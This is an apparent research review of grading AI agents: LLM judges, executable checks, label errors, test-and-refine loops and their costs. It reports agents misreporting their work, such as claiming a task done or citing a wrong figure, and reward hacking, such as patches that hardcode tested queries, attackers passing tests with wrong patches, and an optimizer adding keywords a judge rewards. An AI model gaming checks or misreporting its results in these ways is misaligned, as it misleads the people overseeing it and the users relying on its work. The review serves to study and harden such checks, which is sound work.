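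Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent. They also tested two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge selects relevant screenshots and reads the list of actions. The last column of the table is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two raters corrected for chance.

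| Judge | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

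Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Universal Verifier's design, because giving the older judges GPT-5.2 raised their agreement with people only modestly or lowered it. The table partly supports this. With any model, the Universal Verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds than the older judge. But most of the fall in false positives comes from the model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passes 36% of failures, not far below WebVoyager's 45%. The design matters more for false negatives. With GPT-5.2, the older judges reject about half of all successes, while the Universal Verifier rejects about a third.

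Judges with the same kappa can differ in ways that matter for training. In a separate test of models within the Universal Verifier, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both had a kappa of 0.68, but GPT-5.1 passed 17% of the failures while GPT-5.2 passed none.

The 1% figure is probably optimistic. It is based on about 59 failed runs, and even a verifier that passed none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to 5%. The expert who designed the verifier had also used these 140 runs to measure progress during development.

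On a second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 31%. WebVoyager's judge passed 60% of the failed runs and WebJudge passed 40%. When they used GPT-5.2, these rates were 28% and 26%. About one run in six was successful, so the Universal Verifier's precision was a little over 60%. This is lower than GPT-4o's precision on AgentRewardBench, even though the Universal Verifier had a lower false positive rate.

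The verifier influenced the labels in this second set. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their judgments. They changed 34, including 31 from success to failure in line with the verifier. Before the changes, kappa was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between annotators. Afterwards, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.63. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore holds only for labels given after the annotators had seen its verdict.

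Some of those changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and an annotator passed its work, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same search results. But the annotators did not review the older judges' reasoning in the same way, so the comparison favours the Universal Verifier.

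Results on a phone benchmark give less support to elaborate judge designs. Wang, Gu and colleagues wrote a simple judge that reads the instruction, the actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. It was the most accurate method with three of the five models and within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. Among the four stronger methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%. The comparison did not include the Universal Verifier, and judging a phone task may require less searching through screenshots than judging a long browser session.

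### Three weeks of expert work against a day of automation

The Universal Verifier took one expert three weeks and 32 experiments to build. It contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7, and better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the gain.

Rosset and colleagues also tried to automate the expert's work. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the code and the general design principles, but left all the prompts blank. The agent edited the prompts, measured agreement with the human labels and undid any change that raised the false positive rate. After about a day, kappa levelled off at around 0.55. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. The agent also had a head start from the code and principles, which the expert had spent three weeks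 working out.

The agent mostly fixed individual failures by adjusting a threshold or tightening a sentence, while the expert looked for what the failures had in common. For example, after seeing the verifier reject many runs over trivial faults, the expert added a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones. Rules like this produced the largest gains.

The agent further improved the expert's finished prompts. Its most useful change gave the final step the rubric score and let that step fail a run scoring 95% or more only for a specific critical fault. The size of these gains is uncertain because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across reruns of the same prompts.

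### A judge that looks for evidence and can abstain

The Universal Verifier works only from a recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can also examine the computer or phone after the agent has finished. It first finds out which applications, folders and databases exist, then lists requirements. To check them, it can take new screenshots, read files or query databases, using each result to choose what to inspect next. It can't change anything on the machine.

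VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence by its source. A file or a screenshot taken after an action is attested evidence. The agent's closing message is asserted evidence, which VeriCUA can use to decide where to look but not to show that a requirement has been met. On a live machine, confirming a requirement takes one attested finding from something that persists, such as a saved file, and rejecting it takes two separate findings against it. VeriCUA then applies fixed rules to the results. It passes the task if every essential requirement is confirmed, fails it if any is rejected, and otherwise abstains.

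Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software), using each benchmark's own grading program as the reference. They compared it with a single-pass judge and with checks that a model wrote for each task. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. The table counts VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

| Benchmark | Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
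|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 78.4% |
| | Generated checks | 16.9% | 15.2% | 82.4% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 90.5% |
| OSWorld | Single-pass judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
| | Generated checks | 25.9% | 21.9% | 75.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard | Single-pass judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 71.6% |
| | Generated checks | 21.7% | 27.5% | 76.9% |
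| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 86.4% |

VeriCUA had the fewest false positives on all three benchmarks. It reached a decision on 82% of AndroidWorld runs, 78% of OSWorld runs and 70% of ScienceBoard runs, and its accuracy on those runs was 95%, 89% and 92%, respectively. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard, it recognized fewer successes than the generated checks, partly because it abstained. Treating abstentions as failures during training would push the policy away from some correct work. Excluding those runs would avoid this but leave fewer runs in the group. Sun, Yu and colleagues did not train an agent with VeriCUA.

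The single-pass judge was a weak baseline, since it was given only the instruction and the final screenshot. Its accuracy on ScienceBoard was below the 76% that rejecting every run would achieve. The AndroidWorld comparison is also small, since VeriCUA's false positive rate is based on three errors in about 40 failed runs.

VeriCUA's advantage was smaller on recordings, which give a single-pass judge more information. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call scored 57.0%, but the gap narrows to 68.3% against 65.2% if successes and failures count equally. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard recordings.

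A stronger model can therefore make up for a simpler method if the recording contains the evidence, but it helps much less when the evidence is missing. On the live AndroidWorld runs, using a stronger Gemini model raised the accuracy of the judge that saw one screenshot only from 78.4% to 79.7%.

### What causes the errors

Missing evidence also explains many of the LLM judge's errors in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program to check it. People graded 120 completed runs, and the programs gave the same verdict on 113 of them. The LLM judge did so on 95, even though it went through the record of actions, chose the steps most likely to matter and could request more screenshots.

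The judge missed errors that barely show on a screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or formatting applied to the wrong selection. In terminal work, the line the judge needed had often scrolled out of view. The program could read the cell or the file directly.

Even a low error rate on individual requirements adds up over a whole task. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items, and the programs agreed with people on 97.3%, but an average OpenComputer task has about seven items. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get every item right on only 57% of tasks. It matched the overall verdict on 79%, which is higher because errors can cluster in the same tasks and one wrong item doesn't always change the outcome.

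Wei and colleagues' comparison leaves out the tasks on which programs do worst, 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not fully check, such as that an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The judge also had no access to the files.

That access helped VeriCUA on AndroidWorld. When it could only look at the screen, it decided 45% of the runs and recognized 58% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, these figures rose to 82% and 88%, with no additional false positives. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that seeing more of a recording can help too. A judge that saw only the last screen was 76% to 84% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 91% for their simple judge. But more images don't always help. At about the same cost, 16 sharper screenshots gave better results than 192 blurred ones.

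Without good evidence, a judge has to rely on what the agent wrote. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge with and without a view of the final page. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with only the agent's reasoning and actions, so much of its verdict must have come from the agent's own account.

An agent's account of its work can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, although a screenshot showed that the abstract gave 2.8%. In an example from Sun, Yu and colleagues, an agent told to record one video recorded three and said it was done. Both of the methods compared with VeriCUA passed the agent's work, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

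Across the three live benchmarks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false claims of completion. It accepted the other 20%, which is well above its false positive rate for failures in general, so a policy that learned to claim success after every attempt could raise the overall false positive rate.

Judges also reject good work because they invent requirements. One task in Rosset and colleagues' study was to find a live music event in Nashville and songs by the artists performing there. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without these criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The Universal Verifier's instructions now forbid criteria that aren't part of the task.

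Writing the rubric before seeing the agent's work keeps the judge from choosing criteria that the agent has already met, which tended to happen when a single model call wrote and scored the rubric. VeriCUA risks this because it writes its requirements after the agent has finished and it has inspected the machine. The judge in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* made two of its mistakes that way. VeriCUA's rule is that every essential requirement must follow from the instruction, and that findings from the machine can only be used to interpret the instruction or decide where to look.

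A rubric can also penalize one mistake several times. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the person with the longest surname among the members of two bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If each later criterion depends on the earlier answer being right, the agent loses marks at every step. The Universal Verifier deducts marks for the wrong name but gives credit for the search that followed. The agent still fails on outcome because the user got the wrong answer, so the correction matters most when the process score serves as a partial reward. In that case, it prevents one early mistake from giving a mostly sound run a very low score.

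### How good are the reference labels?

All these error rates are reliable only if the reference labels are right, but people often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs that two experts labelled for AgentRewardBench, 88.4% of the phone runs and about 80% of the browser runs in Rosset and colleagues' second set. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, 80% agreement means each is wrong about 11% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator on only about 89% of runs. Discussion or a third opinion removes some of these errors, but not those the annotators share.

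Label errors distort the measured false negative rate most when successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the labels are wrong for 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Then 140 runs are labeled as successes, but 45 of them actually failed. A perfect judge rejects those 45, so its false negative rate appears to be 45/140, or 32%. Similar label errors may help explain the Universal Verifier's strictness. It rejected 62% of the runs that annotators passed on their own, and 35% of those they passed after reconsidering.

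Experts can also apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one of these, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. A strict judge that rejects such a run is counted as wrong under AgentRewardBench's labels, even though the reviewing expert rejected it too.

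Benchmarks' official grading programs are not a safe alternative to LLM judges. On AgentRewardBench, they recognized only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. VeriCUA's test on WebArena, one of the benchmarks AgentRewardBench covers, uses the official program as its reference, so some of the verdicts it counts as errors may be correct.

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on 814 recorded runs from three benchmarks. When it reached a decision, it contradicted the official label 81 times. A language model from another family, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA in 51 of these cases and with the official label in 20, and was unsure about the other 10. A second language model reached a decision in 51 cases and agreed with VeriCUA in 34 of them. Because VeriCUA also relies on a language model, these two models may share some of its mistakes.

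On the live OSWorld runs, Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives to errors in the official grading. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to between 5% and 6%. The other two methods may have been right about some of the same runs, so correcting only VeriCUA's score would exaggerate its lead. Auditing disagreements also misses runs where VeriCUA and the official grading program made the same mistake.

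The same kind of judge can score well or badly depending on the runs and labels used to test it. In its original test on 300 tasks, WebVoyager's judge, then running on GPT-4V, agreed with people 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.70. In Rosset and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.31 on one set and 0.13 on the other. Comparing the Universal Verifier's 8% with VeriCUA's 7.7% therefore can't show which is more accurate. Both would have to be tested on the same runs, with labels that neither had influenced.

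## How reliable are tests and state checks, and what does a test-and-refine loop add?

A program that grades agents' work usually gives the same verdict each time it grades the same work, but that verdict can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, and repeated grading would never reveal this mistake.

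One fault of this kind can make a whole benchmark unreliable. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench and discarded all of them. On 35, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. On another, the check treated a web page as safe when the browser failed to start. The last task's check gave opposite verdicts on the same submission, so even executable checks aren't always consistent.

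### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks give a coding agent a bug report from a real software project. The project's developers have already fixed the bug and written tests for their fix. The agent's patch passes if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Such tests can reject a correct patch, for example because they check for an error message that isn't in the bug report. They can also accept a wrong patch that happens to work on the few inputs tested.

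In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because faulty tests are one reason models fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) lists the audit as not peer-reviewed.

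Training tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym with two agents, one built on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. To report that a task's tests were too strict, an agent had to write a different fix and run the tests to show that they rejected it. The agents found such a fix on 1,091 tasks (48%), and on 963 of these, both agents considered it reasonable. The 48% is the share of tasks with at least one such fix, not the false negative rate, which is the share of a policy's correct fixes that the tests would reject. In all but one case, the audit repaired the task by adding the missing requirement to its description and left the tests unchanged.

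Tests that are too loose are also common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. These figures show how many tasks can be passed with a wrong patch, not how often an ordinary agent submits one.

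*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives a figure closer to ordinary use. It confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded trajectories in SWE-smith, a training set for coding agents. This puts the precision of those rewards at 93.5%, or lower if the audit missed any wrong fixes.

The audit also tested SWE-bench Pro V2, the second version of a benchmark with longer tasks, released after 404 hours of repairs. For 23 of 100 sampled tasks, it still found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests.

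### Thirty-eight documents with the wrong number

A check can also accept the right answer without testing the part that matters. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 checks for office tasks such as financial memos, and all of them gave full marks to the reference answers. They then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the number was just one item in a weighted average.

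GRPO could still learn from such a small drop if all the other documents in the group scored the same, because dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the difference. But scores usually differ for other reasons too. A document with the right number and a few formatting faults could easily score below a polished one with the wrong number, and training would then favour the wrong number.

Shi and colleagues recommend making the main facts a strict requirement, so that a document with the wrong headline number fails even if the rest is good. But strict requirements have to be chosen carefully. In a task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, the agent must schedule a meeting by email and calendar. If it takes slightly different steps or makes a small formatting change, it gets zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing.

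### How well do agents write checks?

Developers who generate thousands of training tasks can't write every check by hand, so they often have language models write them. Yin and colleagues tested 19 models at this job on 222 tasks from six benchmarks. For each task, an agent received the same instruction and environment as a solver would, and had to write a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. The tasks covered function calls (95), changes to application state (80) and software patches (47).

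The researchers ran each finished check on solutions that its author had never seen, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid solutions consisted of one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants that changed the presentation or reached the goal another way. The other 3,427 were invalid. Of these, 2,629 had ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses, and 798 were deliberate attempts to fool a check.

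The main score, normalized balanced accuracy, is

$$\text{share of valid solutions accepted} + \text{share of invalid solutions rejected} - 100$$

with both shares in percent, averaged over tasks. If a check always reaches a verdict, this is Youden's index J multiplied by 100. The table shows eight of the 19 models, all running in the same agent software.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
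|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. The agent software also affected scores. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score of all 36 combinations tested, while all four GPT models did worse in OpenAI's own Codex.

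The average model's checks accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on function calls, 40.2% on software patches and 27.7% on state changes. Resistance to attacks was a poor guide to quality. On state changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected every attack but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

In detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch of 222 checks written by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 rejected everything, depending on the settings. These figures imply that Astra's other checks wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid solutions.

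Checks that reject everything also make the models look better at catching invalid solutions, because they never accept one. Astra's checks in the table failed to reject 5.4% of invalid solutions. If a third of those checks reject everything, the rate on the remaining tasks is about 8%.

In GRPO, a check that rejects every rollout gives the policy no training signal and wastes the compute spent on the task. In the training log, the task looks the same as one that is too hard for the policy. A method such as Reinforce-Ada, which gives hard tasks extra rollouts, would waste even more compute on it.

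### Why the agents' own tests missed the faults

The agents could test their checks before submitting them, but this didn't help. To find out why, Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote for 12 tasks. Each check imposed a condition that was not in the task.

In one banking task, the agent had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. To catch unrelated changes, the check listed the tools that a solution could use, but the list left out a permitted tool that only looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the check rejected them. In a shopping task, the check had to find three office items but recognized them by a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, so it counted two items and rejected every valid solution.

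For eight of the 16 checks, the agent had tested only solutions that its check already allowed. On one task from the Django web framework, the check wrongly rejected changes to a certain kind of file, but the agent's test solution changed a different file, so it passed. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. Tests with bad solutions would not have exposed it either, because when a bad patch changes one of the forbidden files, the check rejects it for the wrong reason and the verdict still looks right.

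With the other eight checks, the agent never saw a valid solution pass, and admitted this in its final message. Agents could run code or commands in the environment only 20 times per task, and exploring counted toward the same limit as testing. When Astra reasoned at high effort instead of low, it reached the limit on 77 of the 127 state and patch tasks, up from 4, but its overall score hardly changed. Yin and colleagues picked the 16 checks to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

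Running a real solution before writing a check can make the check more reliable. On another shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two checks. It wrote one after carrying out the requested exchange and recording the result, and that check accepted all nine valid solutions. The other was based on an exchange the model had never managed to run, and it accepted none of them.

### The steps of the loop

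A test-and-refine loop builds such trials into the writing of a check. For the flight booking, it could work like this:

1. **Draft the check.** A model writes a program which confirms that the right reservation has the new flight and the upgraded cabin, and that nothing else has changed.
2. **Run it on a reference solution.** If the check rejects a booking that is known to be correct, something is wrong with the check or the task. This step catches checks that reject everything.
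3. **Run it on valid alternatives.** One agent might look up the customer's other reservations first, and another might word its confirmation differently. A check that rejects either has added a rule of its own.
4. **Run it on corrupted solutions.** These could include the right flight on the wrong reservation, a flight change without the upgrade, or a confident closing message with no change at all. Each should contain a single fault, so that a rejection shows that the check caught that fault.
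5. **Repair the check and run every example again.** A repair that blocks a bad solution can easily block a good one too.
6. **Repeat** until all the verdicts are right, or drop the task.

The examples also need testing. Yin and colleagues did this for their benchmark by removing or weakening one condition of a check at a time. If no verdict changes, none of the examples tests that condition.

Many developers carry out only part of this procedure. Scale's 603 checks had passed step 2, but step 4 exposed their weakness. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tried its checks, which an agent carries out in a web browser, on buggy and repaired versions of 200 applications. The test for the bug passed 0.2% of the time on the buggy versions and 99.8% on the repaired ones. That is a strong result for steps 2 and 4, but it covers only each application's original bug and its developers' own fix, so it doesn't show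 how the checks handle a different or partial repair.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, used LLM judges to find mistakes in its checks. Each judge inspected a patched program, built it and ran the check. People then reviewed the cases where the judges and the check disagreed. The finished check alone decided the score. This limits the effect of a judge's mistakes, because people can catch them before the check grades any agents.

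### What the loops gained

Repairing a check without running it can replace one error with another. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps were defective and rejected the reference patch. A loop that accepted a repair only after running it in an isolated container fixed 9 of 11 weak coding tasks. That sample is small, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports a similar success rate on a larger set, with a new test produced and verified by execution for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith.

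*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a loop to create training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent proposes a task and a check. A second reviews whether the instruction is clear and the check makes sense, and a third tries the task on a live machine to see whether it is possible and whether the check grades the result correctly. Their objections go back into the next round. The system produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were suitable for reinforcement learning.

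With the full loop, 94.5% of the generated checks ran properly. The share fell to 62.3% without the reviewing judge, 78.1% without the repair agent, and 86.2% without a set of fixed rules.

A check that runs can still give the wrong verdict. When experts graded ten trajectories for each application, the finished checks agreed with the experts on 82.5% of cases. Lv and colleagues don't say how many of the errors were false passes. They also didn't train an agent on checks from a weakened loop, so the ablation doesn't show how the extra checking affected learning.

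In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites for training web agents, covering shopping, banking and four other areas. Many tasks on these sites were impossible because of broken links, missing buttons or contradictory data. An impossible task has much the same effect as a check that rejects everything, because every attempt fails.

In their loop, fixed rules and four GPT-4 verifiers look for defects. The system repairs the most serious one, checks the affected pages again and continues until it can find a sequence of actions that completes each task. They compared this with simpler methods, including a single pass in which GPT-4 looks for every kind of defect at once:

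| Method | Tasks that can be completed | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| Single GPT-4 pass | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority of five GPT-4 passes | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Verify-and-repair loop | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The first column favours the loop because it measures whether the tasks can be completed, which is also the loop's condition for stopping. Human success is a more independent measure, and it shows a large gain over the single pass but only a small one over AutoGen. Most of the improvement came early, with 90.7% of tasks possible after three rounds.

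Agents trained on the repaired sites also did better. A policy trained with PPO on sites from the full loop succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on new generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier that checks whether tasks are possible, the share of possible tasks fell to 75.6% and the policy's success rate to 38.5%. They did not train a policy on sites from the single GPT-4 pass, but the 38.5% gives a rough idea of how one would do, since a similar share of the tasks on those sites (70.4%) were possible.

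The reward mattered almost as much as the sites. With fully repaired sites but a reward only for finished tasks, not partial progress, the success rate was 42.6%. The policy had fewer than 10 million parameters and chose from a list of the actions available on the page, so a large language model might cope differently with broken sites.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added an attacker to the loop. They first told three frontier models to look for shortcuts on 1,968 command-line tasks, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). In each round of the loop, one agent tries to pass the check without doing the task, a second changes the check to block the trick, and a third attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the honest attempt passes.

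The results depended heavily on the benchmark. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of previously published tricks fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, it fell only from 50% to 39%. When a stronger model than the one in the loop looked for its own tricks on Terminal-Bench, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. KernelBench uses the same grader for every task in the experiment, so a repair for one task protects them all, whereas Terminal-Bench tasks have their own tests and many weaknesses need separate repairs.

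To save compute on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the honest agent with the reference solution. The loop then blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference solution didn't use, and nothing in the loop detected the mistake. Testing with the valid alternatives in step 3 could catch this kind of error.

### When the loop optimizes against its own grader

A test-and-refine loop optimizes for whatever its grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops in which one language model rewrote an agent's prompt and another judged the results. In one contract-review task, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords, so the first model added an instruction to the prompt to include them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was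 no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

Wrong labels can also mislead a loop. In one case, a data-processing error marked contracts as acceptable even though they lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse. A mislabelled example could similarly damage a check in a test-and-refine loop, because the loop would keep revising the check until its verdict matched the wrong label.

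Success on the examples used for tuning may not carry over to others. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it matched the reference scores on 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a language model had scored the rest, so the drop may partly reflect a difference between the engineers' scores and the model's.

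Wahi's report covers one developer's systems, with 9 to 100 cases per task and mostly single runs. The loops changed prompts, not model weights, so they don't show how quickly reinforcement learning would find the same weaknesses.

A common precaution is to keep some examples out of the loop and use them only for measurement. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which suggests that the prompt was not merely fitted to the tuning cases. But the same judge graded both sets, so a trick that exploits the judge, such as adding keywords it rewards, would raise both scores equally. Detecting such a trick requires human labels or a second grader that the loop does not optimize against.

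## What does each way of grading cost?

A developer pays to write and test an executable check once per task, no matter how many rollouts it grades. With a judge, a new task needs little preparation, but every verdict costs money. Some work serves all tasks, such as the three weeks an expert spent building the Universal Verifier. Every $1,000 of such work adds one cent per verdict when spread over 100,000 verdicts.

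### The price of a verdict

Wang and colleagues give the clearest price for judging agents in training. Their GPT-5 judge cost about $1.80 per training step, or about $173 for all 96 steps. Each step had at most 1,024 verdicts, so a verdict cost about 0.18 cents. The price per verdict may have been slightly higher, because rollouts that ended early over a badly formed tool call didn't need the judge.

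That judge read text records of at most 20 turns. Judges that search through screenshots or collect their own evidence need much more computing:

| Method | Work graded | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' judge | Tool-use trajectory | 0.18 cents |
| Universal Verifier | Browser run with 47 screenshots | 65 model calls |
| Script written for the task | Live phone | 16,200 tokens, 60 seconds |
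| VeriCUA | Live phone | 39,200 tokens, 97 seconds |
| Simpler judges, average per call | OSReward recording | about 8,500 tokens |
| VeriCUA | OSReward recording | 345,000 to 378,000 tokens |

The Universal Verifier makes one call per screenshot to rate its relevance, one for each screenshot it selects for closer analysis, and eight more. In Rosset and colleagues' example, it selects 10 of 47 screenshots, which makes 65 calls in total. A smaller model can do the 47 relevance ratings. Each extra vote repeats only the last three steps, so five votes take 77 calls instead of 65. But all five use the same rubric and extracted evidence, so they can't correct a mistake in either.

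Some of a judge's work depends only on the task, so a trainer could do it once for a whole group of attempts. Sharing one Universal Verifier rubric among 16 attempts would save only two calls per attempt, but it would hold all 16 to the same criteria. Rosset and colleagues attribute the variation between reruns of their verifier to differences in its generated rubrics.

VeriCUA could save more time by reusing its checks. Sun and colleagues report that writing checks takes about half of VeriCUA's 100 seconds per rollout, and that the checks also work for other attempts at the same task. Grading eight attempts would then take about 450 seconds of work instead of 800.

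### The price of a check

An untested check can cost very little. Wang and colleagues paid $2.21 per 100 samples for the code that compares the database before and after a rollout. A sample could be one task or one environment with its ten tasks, so the code for each task cost between 0.2 and 2.2 cents, the same as 1 to 13 verdicts from their judge.

A tested check costs far more. Lv and colleagues paid $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task for ScaleCUA's loop, which tries out candidates on a live machine. That price includes inventing the task and preparing its starting state, which a developer using a judge would also have to pay for.

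The price could also be an underestimate. If "accepted" refers to all 24,000 tasks the loop produced, not just the 3,000 kept for reinforcement learning, each task in the training pool cost about $8.

### How many rollouts pay for a check?

Let B be the cost of building a check, c the cost of running it once and j the price of a judge's verdict. Grading N rollouts of the task costs B + Nc with the check and Nj with the judge. The two are equal at

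$$N = \frac{B}{j-c}$$

A check that costs $1 to build and almost nothing to run becomes cheaper than a judge at 0.18 cents a verdict after about 570 rollouts of its task. Wang and colleagues' training run averaged at most about 30 rollouts per task. Building $1 checks for all 3,315 tasks would have cost $3,315, compared with $173 for the judge.

The comparison changes with the kind of judge. The last two rows below assume that each Universal Verifier call costs as much as one of Wang and colleagues' verdicts, and that VeriCUA costs 40 times as much as a single verdict because it uses roughly 40 times as many tokens on recordings.

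| Way of judging | Price per rollout | Rollouts to repay a $1 check | Most a check may cost if it grades 30 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.18 cents | 570 | 5 cents |
| Five votes | 0.9 cents | 114 | 26 cents |
| VeriCUA on a recording | 7 cents | 14 | $2.10 |
| Universal Verifier | 11 cents | 9 | $3.40 |

These prices come from different systems, so the table is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. A single-pass judge of desktop work has to read screenshots, so it would probably cost more than 0.18 cents, which would lower the break-even from 570.

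Running a check can also cost money. On a machine that costs 5 cents an hour, a test suite that takes longer than about two minutes costs more than one of Wang and colleagues' verdicts. If c exceeds j, the check stays more expensive however many rollouts it grades.

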